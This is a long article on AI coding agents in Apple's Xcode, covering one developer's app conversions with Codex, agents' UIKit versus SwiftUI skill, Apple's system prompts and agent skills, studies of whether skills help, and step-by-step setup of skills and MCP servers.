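Cult of Mac's *Apple Xcode unleashes AI agents for fast and easy app creation* quotes Troughton-Smith's claim that a developer could now write "a full, shippable app every evening". In his own month of experiments, he made prototypes at about that rate, but the apps he prepared for release took two sessions each, and they were all new versions of games he had designed years earlier.

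He also warned, in a post Tsai quotes, that Codex would work for half an hour, "touching and changing every file", and said he had no intention of letting it loose on his existing apps. If an agent does this to an app already on sale, the developer has to review every file or risk passing a new bug on to customers.

He seems to have kept to this. That same month he was reviving Coppice, a mind-mapping app with about 72,000 lines of code, which its original developer had entrusted to him. Codex found the code causing some difficult bugs, but Troughton-Smith wrote the fixes by hand. Codex also worked out Coppice's file format from a single sample and produced test documents. His account doesn't describe Codex editing the current code of any app he had on sale.

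### SameGame in one prompt

By 5 February, Troughton-Smith had tried something harder, using Codex to convert an old version of his puzzle game SameGame to Swift. Players remove groups of same-colored gems. According to the game's App Store page, bigger groups score more points, and each level is harder to reach than the one before. The version he used was about ten years old and written in Objective-C, the main language for iPhone apps before Swift. He had since rewritten the game in Swift himself, so the experiment put nothing at risk, and he could compare Codex's conversion with his own.

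Troughton-Smith asked Codex for a complete one-to-one conversion to modern Swift that followed his style file, and ended the prompt with "Leave no ObjC behind". Codex needed no other prompts. He updated a few project settings by hand, such as the oldest system version the app supports. Codex converted the 5,400 lines of Objective-C into 2,900 lines of Swift and replaced outdated system functions with modern ones. The app built and ran the first time, the sound and gameplay worked, and the animated settings screen was intact.

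Tsai includes this result in a post about Xcode 26.3, but it came from the Codex app, not Xcode's built-in agent. High Caffeine Content explains that Troughton-Smith had just switched to the app so that Codex could make bigger changes to a project's folders. The model may have changed too. He credits Codex 5.3 with the whole month's work, but the first release candidate of Xcode 26.3 came with an older model, so he made the timeline app with that one unless he had replaced it.

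### Why old code helps an agent

Someone who asks for a new game leaves most decisions to the agent, such as how many points a group of seven gems is worth. In a conversion, the agent can look up the answers in the old code. Troughton-Smith calls such code a "source of truth" and says he almost always had one.

The compiler also helps, because Swift is stricter than Objective-C about what kind of value a variable can hold and whether it can be empty. Many conversion mistakes show up as build errors, which the agent can fix by checking the original code. An app can contain both languages, so the agent can convert a few files, build, and continue.

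In Apple's *What resources can assist translating Objective-C to Swift*, a support engineer who signs as Quinn says that Apple has no conversion tool of its own. Quinn has seen online reports of great success with generative AI but has no personal experience of it.

Troughton-Smith's project in March, a 3D editor for the Mac and iPad, had no old code to follow. He made it in the Codex app without a plan and without looking at the code. In the Mastodon thread *Back at it*, he says he spent two 16-hour days on it. It took longer than the other projects partly because there was no old code, but also because it was bigger.

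One exchange in the thread shows the difference, though. Another user noticed an unstable pattern where the surfaces of two objects overlapped, and suggested a technical term Troughton-Smith could use in a prompt to get rid of it. Troughton-Smith thought the effect was appropriate, because the 3D program Blender does the same. In a conversion, he could have settled the question by opening the old app. Someone else suggested giving Blender's public source code to Codex, but he was wary of its license; developers can only safely use code as a source of truth if they have the right to copy it.

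### What a clean build leaves open

The converted SameGame was 46 percent shorter, and much of that is to be expected. Objective-C usually splits each class into two files that repeat some information, while Swift needs only one. Codex may also have removed the old version's code for Flurry, an analytics service that no longer worked. But the code would also be shorter if Codex had left out a feature, so the line count is weak evidence of whether the conversion is complete.

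A clean build doesn't rule out changes in behavior either. In Objective-C, for example, calling a method on a missing object usually does nothing, but Swift code that assumes the object exists will crash. A harmless flaw in the old game could therefore become a serious one in the new version.

Saved games are another risk. Some Objective-C apps store the names of their classes in their saved files. Swift normally adds the name of the app's module to each class name, so a converted app may be unable to read the old files. Such an app would work on a phone with no saved games, but existing players would lose their progress when they updated.

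In his next experiment, Troughton-Smith had Codex port the Swift version of SameGame to Android. The early builds ran, but the buttons, menus and game logic didn't work. He got them working over two sessions by repeatedly sending Codex back to the iPhone code. The port was harder than the Swift conversion because Android also has different system functions.

The most useful test of a conversion is to give both versions the same input and compare the results. This would be fairly easy for SameGame, because the result should depend only on the player's moves once the gems are in place.

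1. Run the old game on a few thousand fixed boards with a list of random moves for each, and record the board and score after every move.
2. Play the same moves in the Swift version and stop at the first difference.
3. Add cases that random play could miss, such as tapping a single gem or finishing with exactly the score needed for the next level.
4. Install the new version over the old one, and check that saved games, high scores and settings are still there.
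5. Compare screenshots from several devices, and check that the sound comes back after a phone call.

The expected results have to come from the old game, not from the agent's new code.

Troughton-Smith doesn't report any tests like these, or the comparison with his own Swift version. He made the game and knows it well, so he would probably notice a wrong score or a broken animation while playing it. He could more easily miss a fault that appears on only one board in a thousand.

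Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes a conversion that started with much better checks. Andreas Kling used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser, into the language Rust. Kling chose this part because it was relatively self-contained and already covered by test262, a large public collection of JavaScript tests. Most old iPhone apps have no comparable tests, so their developers would have to write them before converting the code.

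### A month of ports

Troughton-Smith spent most of the rest of February moving his older work to other platforms.

| Project | What Codex had to work from | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SameGame for Android | The converted Swift code | Two sessions | On Google Play |
| A capture-the-flag game for Apple devices | A 12-year-old project made with the Unity game engine | One night after a first working version | Playable, shared as a test build |
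| Lights Off, a puzzle game, for Android | The current iPhone code | An evening and a morning | On Google Play |
| Pastel, a color palette app, for Windows | 70,000 lines of iPhone code and a mock-up of the Windows interface | Part of the third week | Unfinished test version that doesn't save its data |
| Lights Off for Windows 11 | The old Windows Phone app, plus the iPhone and Android code | An evening and a morning | Submission to Microsoft's store under way |

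The small games took the least time. At the end of the month, Pastel for Windows had only about 10,000 lines of code. It already had many of the main features, but users would lose their palettes when they closed the app. These results don't show that an agent can convert an app of that size in a few evenings.

The ports also needed a lot of guidance. Troughton-Smith sent Codex screenshots when he couldn't describe a problem, and he had to lead it through Google's design style for Android. He says he didn't write a line of code for any of these projects, but he had owned and used the originals for years and could tell when something was wrong.

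Troughton-Smith read some of the code in the first few days, then decided there was nothing to gain from reading it and trusted Codex. Paul Haddad, another developer in Tsai's post, was worried by how quickly he started to skim. A commenter there also questioned Troughton-Smith's conclusion that agents would put an end to cross-platform frameworks, which let developers use the same code on several systems, because separate apps for the iPhone, Android and Windows mean much more code to review. This is a good objection for teams that still review their code, but it matters less to developers who have stopped, as Troughton-Smith has.

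He never exceeded his usage limit, but he expects he would have hit it every week if OpenAI hadn't temporarily doubled it. The doubling was due to end on 2 April.

### Agents that "forget" Xcode

After moving to the Codex app, Troughton-Smith hardly used Xcode's agents again. He told another developer in the March thread that the app felt "so much more capable even with the same model". He still created each project in Xcode from his template, but after that Xcode was "basically just a fancy build and run button".

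Developer Gui Rambo saw agents in Xcode use terminal commands even to read files, and described the problem as the agents forgetting where they were. Rambo liked much about the integration but found this by far the most frustrating part.

Xcode's own tools were only days old when Rambo tried them, and the models had probably been trained on a lot of terminal work, so it isn't surprising that they used the terminal instead. The choice makes little difference when reading a file. It matters more for a build, because a terminal command may use different settings from those the developer selected in Xcode, and the developer may not see the errors in the usual place.

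Rambo had to remind the agents to use Xcode. A developer who keeps running into the problem could put that reminder in the project's instruction file.

### UIKit or SwiftUI?

On 9 February, Tsai added a post in which Troughton-Smith said Codex in Xcode was "way better" at UIKit and its Mac counterpart, AppKit, than at SwiftUI. To show a score in UIKit, the developer creates a label and changes its text whenever the score changes. In SwiftUI, the developer describes a screen that contains the score, and the framework updates the display when the score changes.

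Troughton-Smith suspected that the models had more UIKit code to learn from, and that UIKit's more rigid structure also helped. He added that SwiftUI might never have shipped if agents like these had existed six or seven years earlier.

Rambo agreed. All of Rambo's attempts to have AI models create SwiftUI apps had ended in frustration, but a couple of days with a UIKit app had brought "very interesting results". Rambo had seen many models misplace braces in complex SwiftUI code. They also put too much of the app's logic into the code for its screens, which didn't happen with UIKit.

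Misplaced logic is a bigger problem for an agent than the misplaced braces because it is harder to catch. SwiftUI describes a screen as blocks nested inside other blocks, so braces are easy to get wrong, but a mistake normally stops the build and the agent can correct it. If an agent writes SameGame's scoring rules inside the code for a button, the game still builds and plays normally. The developer runs into the problem later, when a second screen needs the same rules or a test has to check them without the button.

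Neither developer made a controlled comparison of UIKit and SwiftUI. Troughton-Smith's style file ruled out SwiftUI, and his account of the month describes no SwiftUI apps. Rambo was comparing a recent UIKit project with earlier attempts at SwiftUI, some of which probably used older models.

Other developers have had good results with SwiftUI, including the forum user who tried Claude Agent in the first Xcode 27 beta. *Building iOS Apps with AI Agents* (Crosley, 2026) lists SwiftUI screens among the things agents do best. In notes on a Mac app built with Claude Code, Willison called Claude "great at SwiftUI", though it had trouble with newer Swift features for running tasks in parallel. Claude sometimes wrote expressions too complicated for the compiler to check in a reasonable time, but it fixed them by splitting them up.

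Newer models probably explain part of the disagreement, since Rambo's complaint covered attempts over an unknown period and Crosley was writing in June. They can't explain all of it, because Willison (2026), in *I vibe coded my dream macOS presentation app*, describes making a SwiftUI app the night before a talk, in the same month as Rambo's complaint.

Better guidance is another possible explanation. *Why Xcode's AI Writes Better SwiftUI* argues that SwiftUI is hard for agents because many of its rules are unwritten, and that Xcode's agents do better because Apple gives them its own guidance. Xcode 26.3 already included this guidance when Rambo and Troughton-Smith posted, so its availability didn't settle the question for everyone. But Rambo doesn't say whether any of the failed SwiftUI attempts took place in Xcode, so the agents may not have had it.

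The tasks and the standards differed too. A presentation app for one evening needs to do much less than Troughton-Smith's pixel editor, another of his February prototypes, which had floating palettes and a canvas that could zoom and scroll. Rambo was also judging how well the models organized their code, which someone making a small app for personal use may never look at. This difference in standards may matter most, because the same SwiftUI code could satisfy Willison and frustrate Rambo.

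Jacob Bartlett, who writes the blog Jacob's Tech Tavern, made a related argument before Xcode had agents. In *2025: The Year SwiftUI Died*, Bartlett (2025) agrees that models know UIKit better, but focuses on developers' time. Developers put up with SwiftUI's slower performance and missing features because they could write it much faster. If an agent writes the code, UIKit's extra lines take the developer very little time, and its smoother animations and finer control matter more. This argument would hold even if agents wrote code equally well in both frameworks.

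Bartlett later tried it on the iPhone app of Granola, the London AI company where he works. *My Secret Plot to Kill SwiftUI* (Bartlett, 2026) describes how he moved the app's navigation from SwiftUI to UIKit in a week with the help of agents. The company wanted a recording bar that stayed visible throughout the app, which was awkward to build in SwiftUI, and a chat screen that didn't stutter on slower phones. Bartlett sells subscriptions to the blog, and the post's title overstates what the project achieved. He advised against having an agent rewrite a whole app at once, and he kept SwiftUI for most of the screens because it was simpler and quicker to work with, even with agents writing much of the code.

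## What the agents are told about Apple's frameworks

Agents may have more trouble with SwiftUI than with UIKit partly because Apple revises SwiftUI every year. Even if a model's training data includes a change, it probably includes far more code written before that change.

Paul Hudson, who writes Swift tutorials, gives an example in a skill that Remote OpenClaw's *SwiftUI Pro* reproduces. Developers used to make text red with `foregroundColor(.red)`. The current version is `foregroundStyle(.red)`, which also accepts gradients. The old line still builds and looks the same on screen. Apple often "soft-deprecates" functions this way, recommending a replacement without having Xcode show a warning. An agent that only builds the app and fixes errors will therefore leave the old code in place.

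Xcode's documentation search can help, as it did with Liquid Glass in Apple's Landmarks demonstration. But the model has to call the search tool, and it may not if it already has an answer from its training.

### The prompts and guides in Xcode 26.3

Apple adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, which Xcode sends to the model ahead of the developer's request. By 4 February 2026, the day after Apple announced Xcode 26.3, the developer Artem Novichkov had copied these instructions out of the program and published them as *xcode 26 system prompts*. The files are in a folder inside Xcode, so anyone who has installed that version can check them.

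One file, for the coding agents, covers Xcode's tools, the documentation search and the preferred code style. Another describes the open project. Novichkov also lists general rules he found across the prompts. Apple wants models to favor its own languages and frameworks, and to recommend other companies' packages only if the project already uses them. Models should not suggest iPhone-only functions for a Mac app, and should write tests with Swift Testing, Apple's newer testing framework. Some of the rules may not apply to agents. The requirement to always return a complete file, for example, probably belongs to the older chat assistant, since agents can edit part of a file.

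The collection also has 20 guides to new or recently changed features. Four explain Liquid Glass, one each for SwiftUI, UIKit, Mac apps and widgets. Others cover 3D charts, alarms, in-app purchases and Foundation Models, the framework that lets apps use Apple's on-device language model. Jordan Morgan found notes on some of the same subjects in the settings file of Xcode's Codex, according to Swiftjective-C.

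### "Combine is officially dead"

The instruction that attracted the most attention concerns Combine, a framework Apple introduced in 2019 for handling events over time. In a typical use, an app monitors the text in a search field and sends a query once the user stops typing. In 2021, Swift gained async and await, which let a function wait for something, such as a server's reply, and then continue with the next line.

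Apple tells the agents in their prompt to avoid Combine and use the async and await versions of its functions. Novichkov concluded that Combine was "officially dead". Tsai replied that Apple had still not officially deprecated the framework but obviously no longer preferred it for new code.

Tsai's distinction matters to anyone with an older app. If Apple deprecated Combine, developers would normally see warnings throughout their existing code and have to plan for its removal. The prompt only affects what agents write, but it could still leave an app with a mixture of styles if an agent adds a screen that uses async and await to a project that otherwise relies on Combine. A developer who wants to keep Combine may want to say so in the project's instruction file.

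Novichkov was still right about the direction of the effect. If agents write much of the new code, one sentence in a prompt can steer many developers away from a framework, including those who never see the prompt.

### Better documentation, for models

Some developers read the guides themselves. Christian Tietze (2026), in *Xcode 26 LLM Markdown Summaries Are Actually Useful for Humans*, picked out the guide on InlineArray, a Swift array with a fixed size. It lists when to use the new type, such as in code where speed is critical, and when not to, such as for collections that grow. Tietze found this summary "painfully absent" from the public reference pages. Experienced Swift developers would normally have worked this out from the original proposal for the feature.

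Tietze also suspected that a model had written the guides, partly because their tone was inconsistent, and hoped that someone at Apple had checked them. Tone is weak evidence, since a group of human writers can be inconsistent too. Mistakes in the guides could do more damage than mistakes on an ordinary web page, because an agent may apply them in many projects before anyone notices. If a guide gets a function's name wrong, the build will fail and the agent can correct it, but bad advice on when to use InlineArray would make the app slower without breaking the build.

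Saagar Jha, whom Tsai quotes, complained more angrily that Apple had evidently been able to write documentation and improve Xcode all along, but did so only once it would help AI models. Tietze's example supports the claim that Apple could write the documentation, because Apple had a clear explanation of InlineArray but put it in a folder where few developers would look.

Apple's priorities are harder to infer from this. If a model drafted the guides, they may have taken Apple very little work, so they wouldn't show that it took people away from the public documentation. But Apple could then also have published them for developers with little extra work, so Jha's complaint still has some force.

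### From copied files to skills

Tietze suggested copying the guides into other agents' set-ups, but noted that adding them to every project is repetitive and loading them everywhere clutters the context window, and so proposed packaging them as a skill. In *Xcode 26*, harryworld packaged all 20 guides this way. Another community project, *swiftui-skills*, copies the guides from the user's own Xcode installation, which avoids redistributing Apple's text.

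Other developers wrote their own guidance. Hudson published an article on code to watch out for in AI-generated Swift, and what to replace it with, after four people asked him for advice in four days. Readers asked for it as an AGENTS.md file, so he made one. Around March 2026, he began releasing skills, including one for SwiftUI. In *SwiftUI Agent Skill*, he writes that models frequently use deprecated functions, cause surprising performance problems and sometimes make buttons invisible to VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind users. He asks contributors to leave out information models already have, because it wastes tokens.

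Antoine van der Lee had started earlier, and on 10 February Jabrayilov was already recommending van der Lee's skills for SwiftUI and Swift Concurrency, the part of the language that includes async and await. In *Agent Skills explained*, van der Lee says he based the concurrency skill on a course he sells, which has more than 70 lessons. The skill tells the agent to check the project's settings first, because the right advice depends on them. In his own project, the agent found many unnecessary labels telling Swift to run code on the main thread, which the project already did by default.

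### Apple's ten skills

Apple adopted the same format in Xcode 27. In *Xcode 27 ships with agent skills, and you can export them*, Goldsmith (2026) found ten skills in the first beta in June.

| Skill | What it covers | Can developers export it? |
|---|---|---|
| swiftui-specialist | Good practice in SwiftUI, and replacements for old functions | Yes |
| swiftui-whats-new-27 | This year's changes to SwiftUI | Yes |
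| uikit-app-modernization | UIKit code that wrongly assumes one screen or window | Yes |
| test-modernizer | Moving older tests to Swift Testing | Yes |
| c-bounds-safety | Keeping C code from using memory outside its limits | Yes |
| audit-xcode-security-settings | Checking and tightening a project's security settings | Yes, but it relies on Xcode's tools |
| device-interaction | Trying out an app on a device or in the simulator | Yes, but it relies on Xcode's tools |
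| translation | Translating an app's text, with style guides for 14 locales | No |
| translation-coordinator | Dividing translation work among several agents | No |
| ios-dynamic-text | Adapting an app to the user's chosen text size | No |

The command `xcrun agent skills export` saves the seven exportable skills as ordinary folders, which outside agents such as Claude Code can load. The developer first has to make Xcode 27 the active version for command-line tools. Lemeden, in *Using Xcode 27 Skills with Any Harness*, notes that the folders stay in place after a switch back to an older Xcode. The exported copies don't update when Apple revises the originals, so van der Lee recommends rerunning the command regularly. Goldsmith put all ten skills online and planned to update them with each new build of Xcode, so other developers could see what Apple had changed.

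Developers can also read the exported files themselves, which goes some way toward answering Jha. It is still an odd way to publish documentation.

### How an agent finds the right advice

Apple divides each subject into small files so that the agent doesn't have to read everything. *SwiftUI Best Practices, straight from Apple’s Xcode 27 Agent Skill*, also by van der Lee, explains that the agent gets only a short description of each skill at the start of a session. If the developer asks for, say, a screen with a list of songs, the request matches the description of swiftui-specialist, and the agent opens that skill's main file.

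Apple's *swiftui-specialist* file is mostly a list of nine reference files, with notes on when to read them, and contains hardly any advice about SwiftUI itself. An agent building a list of songs, for example, would open the file on ForEach, which SwiftUI uses to create one row for each item.

Apple warns the agents against identifying SwiftUI rows by their position. In a list of songs, for example, if the user deletes the first song, every later song moves up and takes the identity of the one before it, so SwiftUI may animate the wrong row. The agents should instead use something that stays with the song, such as its ID on the server.

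An agent opens a skill only if the description matches the request. For his concurrency skill, van der Lee wrote a long description that lists eight kinds of request that should trigger it. When the request is vague, using the slash command that Apple provides is safer.

The skill on this year's changes includes a case where the obvious correction is wrong. Goldsmith's example works roughly like this:

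```swift
struct ScoreView: View {
    let player: String
    @State private var score = 0

    init(player: String) {
        score = 42
        self.player = player
    }
    // The screen shows the player's name and score.
}
```

`@State` marks a value that SwiftUI keeps for the screen while the app runs. Code like this used to build, but it fails in Xcode 27 because Apple changed how `@State` works and the code now sets the score before the player has a name. Swapping the two lines inside `init` removes the error, but the screen then shows 0 instead of 42. The correct fix is to remove `= 0` from the line that declares the score.

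An agent working from build errors alone could easily swap the lines, see the build succeed and stop. Apple's *swiftui-whats-new-27* therefore includes a warning against reordering and an instruction to read the reference file on `@State` first. Goldsmith suspected that someone at Apple had watched an agent make this mistake.

In both SwiftUI skills, Apple also tells the model that the skill's guidance "unconditionally supersedes" anything from training. This makes sense for functions that didn't exist when the model was trained, but the model may also follow an error in Apple's text when it would otherwise have written correct code.

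### Van der Lee's case for community skills

Van der Lee thinks Apple's SwiftUI skill is good but too narrow. It focuses on how SwiftUI updates the screen and leaves out much of everyday app development, including accessibility, layout, Liquid Glass and most of navigation. He says Apple goes deeper than he does on translation and outdated functions. He also argues in *Using Xcode 27’s Agent Skills in Claude, Codex, and Cursor* that community authors can correct a skill as soon as they see agents making a new mistake, while Apple's updates may have to wait for the next Xcode.

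He has an interest in this, as he sells courses on working with agents, and the comparison ends with the release of version 4.0.0 of his own SwiftUI skill, which combines his advice with Apple's. The comparison is also a little unfair to Apple's guidance as used inside Xcode, because text size is one of the omissions he lists and Goldsmith found a separate Apple skill for it. Developers can't export that skill, so his argument is stronger for people who use outside agents.

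His point about speed is also convincing. Apple has little reason to rush out a new Xcode to fix one model's recurring mistake, but Hudson or van der Lee can change a text file the same day.

### Do skills improve the code?

Tessl's *swiftui-expert-skill* reports a test of van der Lee's skill. Tessl, which offers a tool for installing skills, had Claude Code do nine small tasks, such as a shopping cart and a recipe browser, with and without the skill. With it, the average score rose from about 71 to 94 percent, and the total cost nearly doubled, from $3.83 to $7.38. Van der Lee argues that going without a skill wastes more tokens in the end, because the developer has to correct bad code, but Tessl's figures don't include later corrections.

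Most of the score depends on whether the code uses particular methods, many of which the skill recommends, rather than on whether the app works. So the test shows that Claude Code followed the advice, but doesn't prove the advice was worth following. Two individual scores also fell, including the one for setting the width of a sidebar column, which went from 100 percent to zero.

In *iOS Agent Skills*, Ruslan Popesku reports blind comparisons for eleven skills he wrote. His skill for organizing SwiftUI apps raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score from 6.2 to 9.1 out of 10, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 8.8 to 9.2. Popesku was testing his own work, so the gains may be overstated. Claude's smaller gain is plausible, though, because a model that already writes good code has less room to improve.

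The largest test is much less encouraging, though it isn't about Apple's frameworks. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for general software work, each on ten tasks written for it. Every task was run with and without the skill, using four combinations of agent and model. On average, the code passed 76.9 percent of automatic checks with the skills and 76.6 percent without them. Four skills clearly helped, two clearly did harm, and the other 92 had no statistically significant effect. With only ten tasks per skill, the test could have missed small effects.

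One skill helped by getting the agent to use a software library that the task called for but that the agent otherwise often left out. In the harmful cases, the agent copied the skill's templates even where they contradicted the task, for example by putting files in the wrong place. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang (2026) found something similar with 31 web development skills. Rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples, and a skill that helped one model often did little for another. These findings favor short warnings like the one about `@State`.

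The disagreement with Tessl arises partly because the tests count different things. An app with `foregroundColor` passes the same functional checks as one with `foregroundStyle`, so a skill can modernize the code without changing the pass rate. General skills may also repeat much of what a model already knows. Studies summarized in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) suggest this, and one found that skills worked by supplying knowledge in only 4.5 percent of cases. Apple's skill on this year's changes should do better because it covers functions that are missing from most models' training data. That advantage will shrink as newer models learn those functions.

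The evidence on Apple's own guidance is weaker. The forum user who preferred Claude Agent's SwiftUI in *Really happy with Xcode 27 Beta 1 + Claude Agent results* may have been comparing different models. Goldsmith's `@State` example would make a cleaner test. A developer could give the broken code to the same model several times with Apple's skill and several times without it, and count how often the screen shows 42.

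## Setting up the agents: the guides by Majid Jabrayilov and Fatbobman

In February 2026, developers who had already set up Claude Code or Codex in a terminal found that the same agents in Xcode didn't use most of that setup. Xcode installs its own copy of each agent and gives it a separate settings folder, so skills, MCP servers (programs that give an agent tools) and preferences such as the default model don't carry over. Instruction files still work because they are in the project itself.

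This confused people at first. In *Xcode Intelligence not accessing Claude config (mcp-servers)*, a post on Apple's forum, a user of the release candidate complained that Claude Agent could find the keys for their MCP servers only when told which file to open. One Apple employee suggested checking environment variables and file permissions. Another then explained that this happened because Claude Agent reads a different settings file from Claude Code.

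Xcode's settings for the agents are in `~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant`, where `~` stands for the user's home folder.

| Setting | In the terminal | In Xcode's CodingAssistant folder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's skills | `~/.claude/skills` | `ClaudeAgentConfig/skills` |
| Claude's preferences | `~/.claude/settings.json` | `ClaudeAgentConfig/settings.json` |
| Claude's MCP servers | `~/.claude.json` | `ClaudeAgentConfig/.claude` or `.claude.json` |
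| Codex's skills | `~/.codex/skills` | `codex/skills` |
| Codex's preferences and MCP servers | `~/.codex/config.toml` | `codex/config.toml` |

Sometimes copying one settings file is enough to configure an agent in Xcode. In *How can I use private AI agents in Xcode 26.3?*, a developer could send their employer's code only to private AI services, and had Claude Code working in the terminal with two models from other companies. The developer signed in to Claude Agent with a key from Anthropic, copied `settings.json` from the terminal's configuration folder to Xcode's, and restarted Xcode. When asked which model it was, the agent answered correctly. The same file can also hold a sign-in token, according to *Xcode 26 keeps telling you "Not Signed In"*, so it shouldn't go into a project that other people can read.

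### Jabrayilov's links

Majid Jabrayilov, who makes the heart-rate app CardioBot, writes the blog Swift with Majid. He published his guide on 10 February 2026, when only the release candidate of Xcode 26.3 was out, and he hadn't revised it by June. It is short and consists mostly of file paths.

The first step is to turn on an agent. Jabrayilov opens the Intelligence page in Xcode's settings and selects Codex under OpenAI, which requires a subscription. Developers now click "Get" next to the agent, install it and sign in. At least one user found no "Get" button after upgrading to Xcode 26.6. The answer in *Xcode 26.6 no longer shows the built-in Agents* was to download the agents from the Components page of the settings.

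His next step deals with the outdated agents that came with Xcode 26.3. He recommends installing Codex with Homebrew, a tool for installing command-line programs, and then putting a symbolic link where Xcode expects its own copy. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another one, so Xcode opens the link and gets Homebrew's Codex:

```
ln -sf $(which codex) ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/codex
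```

The part in parentheses finds the terminal's copy. Claude has an equivalent command. The developer only has to create the link once, because Xcode gets the new version whenever Homebrew updates Codex. But the `-f` option deletes any existing file with that name without asking, so it is wise to save a copy of Apple's version first.

Jabrayilov suggests linking the skills folders too, so that the developer maintains only one set. This would have spared Jordan Morgan from updating every skill in three places. But if Xcode's `skills` folder already exists, the obvious command puts the link inside it, and the agent has to look for its skills in `skills/skills`. Linking each skill separately avoids this.

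Finally, the guide lists the configuration files where developers can add MCP servers or change the default model. Jabrayilov doesn't describe testing any of this on a particular project, so the guide is more useful for finding the folders than as evidence that newer agents worked well in Xcode.

### Fatbobman's newer Claude

A developer who publishes a weekly Swift newsletter under the pen name Fatbobman spent two days experimenting with the release candidate. In *Xcode 26.3 + Claude Agent*, Fatbobman reports that the release candidate came with version 2.1.14 of Anthropic's program, which used the model Opus 4.5. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, along with version 2.1.32 of the program.

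Fatbobman replaced the program file in Xcode's folder with the newer version, set the model to "Opus" and asked the agent which model it was using. The reply was Opus 4.6.

A new program on the Mac can change which model runs on Anthropic's servers, probably because the program selects the model to request and the older version mapped "Opus" to 4.5. The agent's answer is reasonable evidence that the swap worked, but models can misreport their own version, so Anthropic's usage records would be a better check. Fatbobman doesn't compare the code the two models wrote.

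The same problem came back with the next model. In *Using Xcode with Claude Opus 4.7*, a user had Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, but Xcode stayed on 4.6 even after the user asked Claude to help change the settings. The user liked Xcode's integration but expected to go back to the terminal for the better model.

### Why MCP servers fail in Xcode

Fatbobman also wanted Claude Agent to use a mail-processing tool, an MCP server written in Python. Copying the usual settings may not be enough, because Xcode starts its agents in a restricted environment.

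When a developer types `python3` in a terminal, the Mac looks for the program in a list of folders called PATH. Many developers add folders to this list in a file named `.zshrc`, which the terminal reads when it opens. Xcode doesn't read that file, so an MCP server that starts in the terminal may not start in Xcode. Fatbobman therefore gives the program's absolute path (its full location on the disk) and writes any variables the server needs, such as PATH, into the settings. The server may need PATH even if its own location is correct, because it may start other programs.

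The separation isn't complete. One user blamed a variable named `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` for switching Claude Agent to the expensive Fable model, but didn't explain in the post where it was set. If Fatbobman is right, Xcode would not have picked it up from `.zshrc`, but a Mac can also have variables that apply to every program.

### Sharing one skill and one server

Suppose a developer named Ana uses Claude Code in a terminal and Claude Agent in Xcode. She wants both agents to have Paul Hudson's SwiftUI skill, which she keeps in `~/.claude/skills/swiftui-pro`, and Apple Text, an MCP server with reference material on Apple's text frameworks. Apple Text is a convenient example because it can't change her project.

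She starts by linking the skill into Xcode's folder. The first command creates the folder if it doesn't exist yet.

```
mkdir -p ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/ClaudeAgentConfig/skills
ln -s ~/.claude/skills/swiftui-pro ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/ClaudeAgentConfig/skills/
```

Apple Text runs on Node.js, a program for running JavaScript. Once she has downloaded and built the server, Ana types `which node` to get the absolute path of Node.js, here `/opt/homebrew/bin/node`. She then adds the server to Claude Code for all her projects:

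```
claude mcp add --scope user apple-text -- /opt/homebrew/bin/node /Users/ana/apple-text/mcp-server/dist/index.js
```

For Xcode, Ana has to edit Claude Agent's own file in `ClaudeAgentConfig`. Jabrayilov and Fatbobman both call it `.claude`, but Apple Text's *Xcode Integration* calls it `.claude.json`. She can run `ls -a` in that folder to list all files, including hidden ones, and edit whichever of the two exists. If it has a "projects" section, she adds her entry there and leaves the rest unchanged.

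```json
{
  "projects": {
    "/Users/ana/Developer/Reader": {
      "mcpServers": {
        "apple-text": {
          "type": "stdio",
          "command": "/opt/homebrew/bin/node",
          "args": ["/Users/ana/apple-text/mcp-server/dist/index.js"],
          "env": { "PATH": "/opt/homebrew/bin:/usr/bin:/bin" }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first path limits the server to one project, an app called Reader. "Stdio" means the agent starts the server as a program on the Mac and exchanges text with it directly. Ana writes out her home folder in full because `~` is a terminal shortcut that may not work in this file.

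She then restarts Xcode, since it usually doesn't pick up changes made while it is running. She runs `claude mcp list` to check the setup in the terminal. In Xcode, she opens the Reader project and types `/context` in the Claude Agent conversation, which should list apple-text as connected. Typing just a slash opens Xcode's list of skills, which should include Hudson's.

These lists show that the agent can find the skill and the server, but it may still not use them. Ana could ask a question about text layout and look in the transcript for a call to `apple_text_route`, Apple Text's recommended starting tool. She could then request a SwiftUI review and see whether the agent opens the skill's file. If the server is missing, she can run the same Node.js command in a terminal. If the server starts there, the problem is probably in Xcode's connection to it.

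Codex users can also check or edit the wrong settings file. In *Xcode 27 and Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) uses `codex mcp list` to check a new server. In an ordinary terminal, this command reads the terminal's settings, so it can list a server that Xcode's Codex doesn't have. Apple Text also directs Codex users to the terminal's settings file, but Apple, Jabrayilov and Morgan all direct them to the separate file in Xcode's folder.

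### One instruction file for Xcode and the terminal

Fatbobman often switches between Claude Agent and Claude Code in the same project. Both read the project's CLAUDE.md, but they need different instructions, mainly about how to build the app. Claude Agent should use Xcode's build tool, while Claude Code, as Fatbobman had set it up, had to use the command line.

The solution uses the variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`, which contains the path to the agent's settings folder. CLAUDE.md contains an instruction to check this variable before doing anything else. If the path includes `Xcode/CodingAssistant`, the agent reads CLAUDE-XCODE.md. Otherwise it reads CLAUDE-PURE.md, which has the instructions for the terminal.

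This is clever, and it could also help with Gui Rambo's complaint that agents forget they are in Xcode. But it works only for Claude, and only if the model makes the check. A developer who connects Claude Code to Xcode through mcpbridge may not need it, because both agents then have the same build tool. The developer could add one sentence to CLAUDE.md telling them to use that tool if they have it and the command line otherwise. Vaughan gives a good reason to prefer Xcode's tool, which returns each error with its file, line and severity, while the command line returns a long text that the model has to interpret.

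CLAUDE-XCODE.md also addresses a problem with larger projects. Fatbobman's app, DataNote, consists of several modules, packages of code that Xcode can build separately. Each has its own scheme, and Fatbobman found that this structure often confused the agent. For example, the agent might change a file in the module AppShared while the scheme for another module, DataNoteCore, is active. If DataNoteCore doesn't use AppShared, Xcode doesn't compile the changed file, and the build can succeed even if the new code is broken.

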